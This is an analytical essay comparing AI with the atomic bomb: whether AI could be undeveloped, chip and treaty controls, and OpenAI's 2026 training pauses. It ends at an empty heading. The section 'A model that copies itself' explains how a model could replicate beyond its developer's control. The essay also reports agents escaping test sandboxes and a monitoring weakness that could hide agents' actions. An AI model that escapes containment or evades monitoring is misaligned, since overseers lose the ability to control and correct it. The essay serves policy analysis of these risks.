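To undevelop AI, people would have to lose the ability to make it, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi thought might happen with the bomb. Stopping work would not be enough, since South Africa stopped work on the bomb and still has its uranium. The ability to make AI depends on published methods, model weights, trained staff, chips, the factories that make the chips, and the businesses that pay for them. Some of these could disappear far more easily than others.

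### What would have to disappear

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, examines the closely related question of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI. Barnett rates each development that would weaken their control as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett wants governments to act early to keep the option of a halt. The table shows the nearest rating beside each part.

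| Part | Could it disappear? | Barnett's nearest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Not without a social catastrophe | Progress in methods: almost impossible to reverse |
| Model weights | Yes, while one developer holds every copy, but not after publication | Release of a dangerous model: almost impossible |
| Trained staff | Yes, over decades, if nobody trains successors | None |
| Chips | Yes, because they wear out | Spread of chips that nobody can track: difficult |
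| Chip factories | Yes, but much of modern computing depends on them | Spread of chip production that nobody can track: difficult |
| Businesses that depend on AI | Yes, at great expense | Society's dependence on AI: difficult |

Published methods are as permanent as the physics of fission, but methods that a company has kept to itself could be lost with its staff, as the recipe for Fogbank was. Barnett thinks that fairly few researchers can meaningfully advance frontier AI, much as the United States had only about fifty good bomb designers in the late 1980s. If nobody replaced these AI researchers, their specialized skills would fade, though programming and statistics would survive because people need them for other work.

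Businesses are a different kind of obstacle because they give people a reason to keep all the other parts. Makrehchi observes that in each wave of computing, use spread quickly to ordinary people while production stayed with a few large firms. If AI follows the same pattern, governments could more easily stop a few companies from training new models than stop everyone else from using existing ones. Barnett's plan would forbid large training runs but let people keep using today's models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous.

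That would make restraint much easier, but it would also leave in place most of what undevelopment has to remove, including the weights, the chips, many of the engineers and the paying customers. Ritchie faced a similar choice over nuclear power and also decided not to insist that countries give it up.

### A finished ability in a file

Pakistan reportedly took years to master the bomb design that China gave it. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with a suitable computer and some free software, without knowing how the developer trained it. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, but that a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

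The main contrast with the bomb is that anyone with a few chips can run an AI model once its weights leak, while a leaked weapon design is useless without fissile material, which governments can still guard. People who have the weights can also modify the model, so someone may later bring out a dangerous ability in a model that seemed safe when it was released.

Even a developer that has never published its weights would struggle to prove that it had deleted them. Training spreads copies across many chips, and developers save more copies during training in case something goes wrong. An employee might have kept a copy, or a thief might have taken one before monitoring began. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Inspectors in South Africa could at least compare the uranium that went into a plant with what came out, but they couldn't check for copied weights this way because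 copying a file uses nothing up.

The more closely open-weight models follow the frontier, the more AI capability is already beyond recall. On a general capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for particular skills: six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026, and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture in September.

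How far open-weight models appear to lag depends on the test. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight ones lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. The longer estimate may be more accurate, because developers can train on questions like the public ones, deliberately or not. Open-weight models are even further behind the stronger models that leading companies have not released.

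If every company stopped training in December 2026, anyone with the right hardware could still run models about as good as the best released earlier in the year. One of those is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI found that it could build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that had appeared in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users. Z.ai cannot take the model back, though browser makers can respond by shipping fixes faster.

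### Chips wear out

The uranium and plutonium used in bombs last far longer than AI chips. Half of a stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, and uranium-235 decays far more slowly. AI chips run hot for long periods and eventually fail, and because they can't be copied like files, every replacement has to come from a factory.

According to Barnett, a small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips, and these plants depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Taiwan as central to chip production and warn that rising tensions there could have extensive consequences. A war could therefore interrupt the supply of chips even if nobody had decided to restrain AI.

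Chip making is also the part of AI development that best fits the argument from tacit knowledge. Barnett calls it one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and says that new processes have historically taken decades to mature. If the factories closed and their engineers scattered, a later generation with all the manuals might need many years to make such chips again. But the world is unlikely to close the factories just to get rid of AI, because people also want advanced chips for phones and other computers. A government could order a plant to stop making AI chips but keep making others. The plant could then resume making AI chips fairly quickly, so the country would have moved to what is called latency in the nuclear case.

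Wear alone would reduce the supply of AI chips slowly. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the world has 10 million advanced AI chips, nobody makes any more, and a fifth of the remaining chips fail each year. After n years, 10 million × 0.8ⁿ would be left. It would take 21 years for the number to fall below 100,000, the larger of Barnett's two figures for training a frontier model, and 31 years to fall below 10,000. Owners could extend these times by running their chips less hard. But in practice the last chips would belong to many owners, who would have to bring them together to train such a model.

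### What would it cost to train a model again?

Better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Suppose a company spends $100 million on computing for one training run, and each year's research cuts the compute needed for the same ability to a third. If the price of chip time stays the same, training an equally capable model five years later would cost about $400,000 ($100 million ÷ 3⁵), which a small company could afford.

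The threefold rate is a common estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes it from a 2024 study and adds that chips also get cheaper, which would lower the cost further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), also citing a 2024 study, gives a range of two to six times a year. Barnett reports estimates from three to 60 times a year. At 60 times a year, the $100 million run would cost 13 cents after five years, so it is not safe to assume that such a rate could last.

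The table shows how much the answer depends on the rate and on whether research or chip production stops. It uses an invented figure for how much the price of chip time would rise if nobody made new chips, a tenfold increase.

| What happens over the five years | Calculation, in $ million | Cost of repeating the run |
|---|---|---|
| Methods improve twofold a year | 100 ÷ 2⁵ | $3.1 million |
| Methods improve threefold a year | 100 ÷ 3⁵ | $0.4 million |
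| Methods improve sixfold a year | 100 ÷ 6⁵ | $13,000 |
| Methods improve threefold a year for two years, then research stops | 100 ÷ 3² | $11 million |
| Research stops at once | 100 | $100 million |
| Methods improve threefold a year, but nobody makes new chips | 10 × 100 ÷ 3⁵ | $4 million |
| Research stops at once and nobody makes new chips | 10 × 100 | $1 billion |

Stopping research keeps the cost of training a model of a given capability from falling, but does not raise it, because people still know the existing methods. Scarce chips raise the cost, but if research continues, about two years of progress cancels out a tenfold rise in the price of chip time. The cost stays above its starting point only if research stops and chips remain scarce. Even a cost of $1 billion would not deter a determined state, though a training run that large would be harder to hide than one costing $400,000.

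The two may not be independent, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement in methods may come from the growth of compute. By its extrapolation, most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could be due to the switch from an older design to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. If that is right, progress would slow once developers could no longer buy more chips, and the run in the example would stay expensive for longer.

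Direct measurements don't settle how fast AI methods are improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models from different dates that used similar amounts of compute, and its estimates of the yearly gain in ability differ by a factor of 16. A halt to chip production would more surely affect the most advanced models than the abilities AI already has. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is faster than the common estimate for improvement in methods, and it could not continue for long without new chips.

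### Does tacit knowledge still protect AI?

Training a frontier model takes judgement as well as chips, and the $0.4 million would not pay for years of failed experiments by people who lacked that judgement.

Bomb designers could pass such judgement on only by training successors, because a beginner could not put questions to a set of drawings. AI engineers can also pass some of it to their models. Models now write much of the leading laboratories' code and do part of their research. An agent that can set up a small training run, read the error messages and try a fix already does some of what a new engineer would learn from an experienced colleague. Whatever skill a model has is stored in its weights, so copying the weights also copies the skill.

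This weakens the uninvention argument for AI but doesn't refute it. A model can provide little information about a company's unpublished methods unless the company has trained it on them or given it access to them. Very few people have run 100,000 chips together for months, and much of what they learned may not be in any training data. A model also can't repair a cooling system or adjust a machine in a chip factory. Researchers could test how much a model helps by repeating the Nth Country Experiment. They would give a few capable programmers an open-weight model and a fixed number of chips, keep them away from anyone with frontier experience, and see what they can train.

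Handing work to models could even make AI easier to lose. Engineers who let a model do the difficult parts get less practice themselves, much as staff at the American weapons laboratories came to trust their computer programs during the testing pause of 1958. If every copy of the capable models then vanished, the engineers might be less able to rebuild them than their predecessors were. But open-weight models make such a loss very unlikely as long as people have chips to run them.

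It is clearer that automating research would make restraint harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that AI will automate intellectual work, including research on methods, relatively early. Barnett points out that rules aimed at human researchers would then achieve far less. A state can notice when fifty well-known scientists disappear into a secret programme, but nobody would go missing if a thousand copies of a model did the work on a private server.

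### What OpenAI's pause stopped

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in late September 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

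OpenAI always meant to resume training the models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes its promise to do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to have to "hit pause" again. This was its second halt in three months. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

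A pause is the mildest of several steps that people tend to run together.

| Step | What stops | What survives | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Training, for a time | Weights, staff, chips and methods | Restart the training run |
| Withdrawing access | Use by some or all customers | The same | Restore access |
| Retiring a model | All use of one model by its developer | The methods, and the weights if the developer keeps them | Load the saved file, or train the model again |
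| Undeveloping | The ability to train and run such models | Perhaps papers and old files | Repeat much of the research and rebuild the industry |

Withdrawing access to a model or retiring it works only if nobody but the developer has the weights. A pause is easier, and OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can briefly stop its most important work and use the time well. It provides little evidence about whether the company could stop for years, when rivals would overtake it and its engineers would leave.

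While testing its defences, OpenAI also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that would let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI warned them. For months, the fix was public but most users did not have it. GLM-5.3 was able to break into Firefox through gaps of the same kind. A pause at one company can therefore help to close such gaps, but it does nothing about the models that can already exploit them.

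### A model that copies itself

All four steps assume that people control the computers a model runs on. A model could escape that control if, without human help, it could obtain computing power, copy its weights to new servers, and adapt when people tried to shut it down. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation.

The file could be copied quickly, since a terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at a billion bits per second, the speed of a fast but ordinary internet connection. No single owner could then delete all the copies, so possession would be irreversible in practice, even though people would know nothing new. Anything the copies did in the meantime, such as publishing stolen data or helping someone make a pathogen, might be irreversible in a stronger sense, because deleting every copy would not undo it.

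The copies would multiply, as neutrons do in a chain reaction, if each set up more than one other, on average, before someone shut it down. Starting with 1,000 copies, an average of 1.2 would give about 38,000 after 20 rounds of copying, while an average of 0.8 would leave about 12. Defenders could therefore eliminate the copies gradually by shutting them down faster than they spread, but this would be difficult if the model hid well or paid for its servers like any other customer.

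Barnett considers releasing a model with these abilities almost impossible to reverse. He cites a study from the research organisation RAND that considered shutting down the global internet, or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even these measures might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses, and either would do enormous harm. Barnett also accepts that a model might spread widely without being able to cause a catastrophe.

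The evidence for the worry is mixed. Agents have already shown some of the abilities it requires by escaping from test environments and hacking outside systems. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to Reuters. That month the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

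None of the incidents that Reuters and Condon describe involved a model that copied itself and stayed beyond its developer's reach. In September the research model got only limited internet access, and OpenAI contained it. To stay out of reach, a frontier model would have to steal its own weights from a guarded server, find a few advanced chips and keep them running for months while people tried to find it. An agent built on an open-weight model would not need to steal the weights, which are already public, but it is less capable. The evidence justifies guarding against such an escape during training and testing, when a developer can still switch everything off, but it does not yet show that any existing model could survive for long on its own.

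Even a model that did would depend on chips that people make, power and repair. People could eventually stop it by cutting off the supply, but if they couldn't tell its servers from other customers' servers, they would have to cut off the other customers too.

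## If the knowledge stays, can the technology still be contained?

Cutting off supplies was also the main idea in the first serious plans to contain the atomic bomb. The planners knew that the physics was public and that other countries would work out the rest. But nobody can make a bomb without uranium or plutonium, and they hoped to control those materials.

### Bohr's appeals

Niels Bohr wanted to start with politics. He urged Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating its control. In a July 1944 memorandum, which he later quoted in an open letter (Bohr (1950), in *Bohr Letter to UN*), he warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He did not explain how control would work, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. By March 1945,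 however, he wanted every major industrial and military enterprise open to international control.

Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression. A month later Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), that rejected the idea of telling the world about the atomic bomb project and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Approaching Stalin would have given away little, since his spies had already told him about it. It might have reduced his suspicion of his allies, though probably not his wish for a bomb.

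### An agency that owns the mines

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote most of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the committee completed that March.

The consultants first considered letting each country run its own reactors under inspection. They decided this could not work, because a reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, and an inspector would have to judge what the owner meant to do with it. They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own and run all the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. Countries could do safer work under licence. If anyone else opened a mine, that alone would be a "red light", so inspectors would not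 have to judge intentions.

The Authority would also do research, including research on explosives, because a mere police force would soon fail to recognise new dangers and would not attract good scientists. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would be far ahead. The consultants also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb, but other scientists immediately and correctly called this impractical.

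President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no great power could veto. Baruch argued that punishment had to be fast because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs only once the whole system was working.

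Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish its own violators. At the end of the year, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

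### Why the plan failed

The simplest explanation for the failure of the 1946 talks on international atomic control is that Stalin wanted the bomb. He had launched a crash programme to build it in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. However, the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet cables showing that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. He may only have wanted to answer American criticism that the Soviet position didn't address inspection.

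American support for international control was also weak. With the army going home, many officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Europe, and they expected the United States to stay ahead for years. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the United States didn't know about its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the United States gave up anything.

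Baruch made things worse by insisting that the veto be abolished. This would have gained very little, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten war whether or not the Security Council agreed. Truman had appointed Baruch largely because Congress liked him, and soon regretted it.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably have failed too, because the two sides faced a problem that neither had created. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet plants were, and only the United States had atomic bombs to drop on those plants. This explanation is the most useful for later cases because it does not depend on Stalin's character, though it assumes that one side is much stronger. A country that can retaliate has less to fear from showing inspectors its factories.

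### Atoms for Peace and India's test

The next American plan did nearly the opposite of what Oppenheimer's group had advised. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would share nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming. The IAEA opened in 1957 both to promote and to inspect this work, but it owned no mines or power stations. Countries received reactors and training in return for promises about how they would use them.

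Canada gave India a research reactor, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on condition that India use them for peaceful purposes. India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel and in May 1974 set off an underground explosion in the Rajasthan desert. It called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had broken no promise. That claim was less absurd then than it sounds now, because the United States had spent years testing nuclear explosives for digging canals and harbours.

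The consultants had foreseen this difficulty in 1946. Under their rules, India would have broken the law by building the reactor, 14 years before the test. Under Atoms for Peace, other governments had to wait to see what India did with the plutonium. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and to whom.

### The treaty's bargain

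Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than President Kennedy feared in March 1963. Four countries had them then, and he said a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the usual explanation. It allows five members to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire any and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. A member can leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

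IAEA inspectors check the nuclear material that governments declare. They weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras. If enough weapons-ready material for a bomb goes missing, they aim to notice within about a month. At first they checked only what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme, partly in buildings at a site they had been visiting regularly. Most members have since accepted a stricter agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium.

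It is hard to know how much of the difference between Kennedy's 25 and today's nine is due to the treaty. Kennedy was describing a danger, and many of the countries he had in mind might never have built a bomb. Six of today's nine, counting Israel, probably had one before the treaty opened for signature. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. Countries that do not want a bomb can also easily sign a treaty against having one, so members' compliance is partly due to which countries joined.

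Still, only four countries have built their first bomb since 1968, although far more could now make one. One of the four, South Africa, later gave its bombs up. The treaty probably helped by giving governments some assurance about their neighbours and a legal reason to press violators, but it could not have done this without American and Soviet support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, describes one group of researchers who argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

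### Chips in the place of uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming each chip and its buyer, and owners would have to report every resale or move. Cameras that reveal tampering would monitor the chips in data centres, and software on the chips could report their location. As Hatz explains, Girish Sastry and colleagues had already argued more generally in 2024 that governments can control chips in ways they can't control data and algorithms, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain.

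Horowitz and Kahn (2025) note in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. This concentration may make chips easier to control than uranium enrichment, since Kemp found that nearly any state could develop a basic centrifuge.

Large training sites are also hard to hide. An AI chip draws roughly one and a half kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 100,000 chips need about 150 megawatts, as much as a city of more than 100,000 homes. All that power ends up as heat. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily find undeclared data centres. But a few chips running a finished model use no more power than a house or a small office, and a developer might spread a training run over many smaller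 sites.

| | Bomb material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Nearly any state, with time | A few companies, for the most advanced chips |
| What gives it away | Radiation and traces of uranium or plutonium | Power use and heat, at large sites only |
| What inspectors can measure | The amount and the enrichment | The number and the location |
| What a cheat obtains | Material for a weapon that someone must still build | A finished model that anyone can copy |

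Inspectors find it much harder to tell what a chip is doing. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could distinguish them by measuring their neutron emissions. A chip gives off no such signal, and the same chip can train a dangerous model or recommend films. Fujimoto and Benz also note that researchers cannot yet examine a model's internal workings and reach a verdict that all experts would accept.

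Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study of nuclear inspections Hatz summarises, was more hopeful. He argued that governments could make checking AI treaties about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if they concentrated on chips and developed the inspection methods in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could read the code at a data centre and report only whether the code complied. That would ease the problem that defeated Baruch, because the inspector would have access to secrets without passing them on. They call the idea speculative, and each government would first have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

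Even perfect control of chips would not contain a model's trained weights. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the release of such weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

### Export controls now

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries without importing any.

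Horowitz and Kahn argue that export controls only buy time, because competitors find substitutes and catch up. The government that imposes the controls must then decide how to use that time, for example whether to invest in extending its lead.

China also restricts exports of some AI technology. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled technologies, while the American government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

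These rules are modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group but lack the treaty's bargain. China has promised nothing in return for American chips and receives nothing for going without them, so it has a strong reason to build its own. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to reject Baruch's plan, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead.

### Could a treaty halt superintelligence?

Under a treaty, each country could give up the race in exchange for some assurance that the others have too. Barnett's plan to forbid large training runs would need such an agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls its proposal a "pause button", treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as one of its strongest precedents because they combine binding promises with independent inspection.

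Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium on AI development. They argue that armies want the same abilities that would trigger a halt, and that without inspections each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work.

Inspections could deter countries from cheating on an agreement to hold back if they caught cheats early and often enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoffs as advocates of racing see them. Each country gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but taking them literally illustrates how reliable inspections would have to be. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the rival to start racing too. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + 2d, or 4 − 2d, and honesty is worth 3. Cheating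 is the worse choice if d is above one half.

Inspections would therefore not have to be perfect. But if a government values winning alone at 10 instead of 4, cheating is worth 10 − 8d, and inspectors would have to catch more than seven cheats in eight. The more a government believes that superintelligence would let it dominate the world, the harder that government is to hold to a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain such dominance, and they think racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, even for the winner. If they could persuade governments that racing alone is worth less than 3, neither side would want to cheat as long as it trusted the other to hold back.

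### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats instead. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail. If that did not work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Burying it would offer limited protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and the project would still be open to insiders and hackers. Knowing this, governments would not try for sole dominance.

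One proposal for containing AI relies on the threat of sabotage. To keep that threat as orderly as possible, governments would agree on what each step of escalation means, build large data centres far from cities, and use the threat to obtain inspections. Nuclear history gives this proposal some support. States do sometimes attack a programme they fear, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But the United States also considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s and held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

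Their objection to a moratorium also applies to sabotage. If a government cannot tell whether its rival is keeping a treaty, it also cannot tell when the rival's project has become dangerous enough to attack. It could attack on suspicion, which needs less evidence than a treaty does, but then it might start a war over a data centre that posed no threat. Nuclear deterrence is simpler in this respect because governments threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would be obvious.

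### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

Horowitz and Kahn think the whole search for an AI version of the IAEA is a mistake, for three reasons. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important use of fission in world politics is the bomb. Second, no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, because chips reach buyers who are supposed to be denied them, competitors catch up, and better methods reduce the need for chips. Third, a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while AI becomes more useful by degrees, so a slightly older model that anyone can download may be good enough for most military and criminal purposes.

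Hatz replies to such critics that a comparison can be useful without being close. We can learn from working out why an IAEA for AI would fail, and the proposals of 1946 show that governments sometimes consider ideas that seemed impossible a year earlier. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that non-proliferation would work for AI.

Horowitz and Kahn's second reason is that a cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. The history of the treaty provides a stronger reply to this reason. The number of nuclear states stayed low even after enrichment came within reach of most countries, largely because of alliances, inspections and a lack of motive. Having no equivalent of uranium therefore makes AI harder to contain, but doesn't rule containment out. Their first reason is a more serious objection, because a country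 that gives up the bomb can still have nuclear power, while one that gives up frontier AI may lose a lot of money.

The disagreement also depends on what people want to contain. For a model that helps criminals break into computers, Horowitz and Kahn are probably right, since similar models are already public. They concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but call it an "ambiguous and unproven concept". Advocates of a halt worry about exactly that case. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose standards countries follow largely because their airlines want to land in one another's airports. A government that expected superintelligence to give it power over all others would have no such reason to comply.

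## Where does the comparison break down?

Critics raise many objections to the nuclear comparison, including Horowitz and Kahn's objection that AI has uses throughout the economy. How much each objection matters depends on what the comparison is used to prove. A difference that weakens the claim that rivalry makes it impossible to stop may strengthen the claim that a technology can't be undone once it has been invented.

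### One weapon and many products

The Manhattan Project had "a clear and singular goal", according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Trinity test made it clear to everyone that the project had reached that goal. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (c. 2019), Martin and Halina argue that AI has no such goal or test, because researchers do not agree on what general intelligence is or how they would recognise it. They add that the bomb's makers worked from well-understood physics, whereas nobody understands the principles of intelligence, so a crash programme in AI would be a much riskier investment.

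The point about principles is now out of date. Companies spent heavily on AI without a theory of intelligence, and the models improved anyway, until they could finish a day's software work and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But AI still has no equivalent of the Trinity test, so a government cannot easily tell when it has won an AI race, or whether there is anything to win. The Soviet Union had no bomb for four years after Hiroshima, while an AI company one release behind its rivals has a product nearly as good as theirs. This weakens the claim that a country has to come first, unless superintelligence would give its owner a lasting advantage.

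AI's gradual improvement also makes partial restraint possible, as in Barnett's plan to limit training runs, whereas a partly developed atomic bomb would have been useless. But Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI's advantages do not plateau. Once a country can destroy its enemy, more warheads add little, while better AI may remain useful, so rivals in AI have no obvious point at which to stop.

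Klyman and Piliero put more weight on the lack of a line between civilian and military AI. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, but the same AI model can serve both purposes. The nuclear line is less sharp than they suggest, as India's 1974 explosion showed. Still, governments could offer countries nuclear power in return for giving up the bomb. Separating AI's benefits from its dangers would be much harder, which strengthens the claim that AI is here to stay. People could in principle lose the ability to make AI, but a great many would pay to keep it.

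Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity and the internet, important technologies that changed society over decades because people and organisations had to change how they worked. They expect people to remain in control of even very capable AI, and they would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to stop the technology from spreading. Martin and Halina had earlier suggested the electrical grid as a better comparison. Private companies built it piecemeal, people disagreed about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

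The evidence from 2026 supports part of this view. A Federal Reserve note (2026) treats AI as a general-purpose technology and says that such technologies typically attract heavy investment before any measurable gain in productivity. Adoption may well take decades. But a model does not need wide adoption to find a weakness in encryption or break into a computer, and AI has become able to do both within a few years. Electricity is probably a better guide than the bomb to AI's effect on ordinary businesses, but not to the most dangerous things AI could do, where the bomb is the better comparison.

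### Companies in place of a secret project

The government was the Manhattan Project's only customer, and few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. The Congressional Research Service cites Groves's account that in February 1944 War Department officials obtained almost a "blank check" from congressional leaders who knew nothing about the bomb. Companies, by contrast, build nearly all AI models. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two. These companies have to tell customers and investors what their products can do.

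The United States could hide that the atomic bomb worked until August 1945, but AI companies cannot hide that AI works because they sell it openly. They can keep particular methods, weights and unreleased models secret, but rivals already know that the investment can succeed. Openness also gives the public a chance to argue about the technology while companies are still developing it, which Americans did not have in 1944, and this is a reason to doubt that AI development is inevitable. However, Roosevelt could have ended the American bomb project with an order, whereas a government that wanted to end AI development would have to pass a law and enforce it against several rich companies.

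Expertise is also less concentrated in AI than it was in early atomic weapons research. Martin and Halina describe how refugees from Europe joined a young generation of American physicists, and how the war then brought most people with the relevant talents into one project. AI researchers work for competing companies and can change employers, so no single laboratory's staff could halt the field by leaving.

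Gibbons thinks the comparison helps in one respect, by drawing attention to how much can depend on one person. An American president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. The heads of frontier AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, decide whether to release models that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people. Some members of Congress want more than one person to approve any first use of nuclear weapons, and some other nuclear states already involve several people in the decision.

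Gibbons also explains that this parallel fails because a nuclear launch can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas a model does its harm later, through the people who misuse it. The delay could help because, although no president can recall a missile, a company that discovers misuse can withdraw its model, provided that nobody else has the weights.

She also wants closer scrutiny of the Manhattan Project label and of comparisons between nuclear safety and AI safety. In her view, all three topics show that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. But officials mostly use the label to call for speed, which tends to make that harder. Calling an AI programme a Manhattan Project brings in the wartime urgency of the original, whether or not the programme's rival is close to anything comparable.

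### How large is the AI boom?

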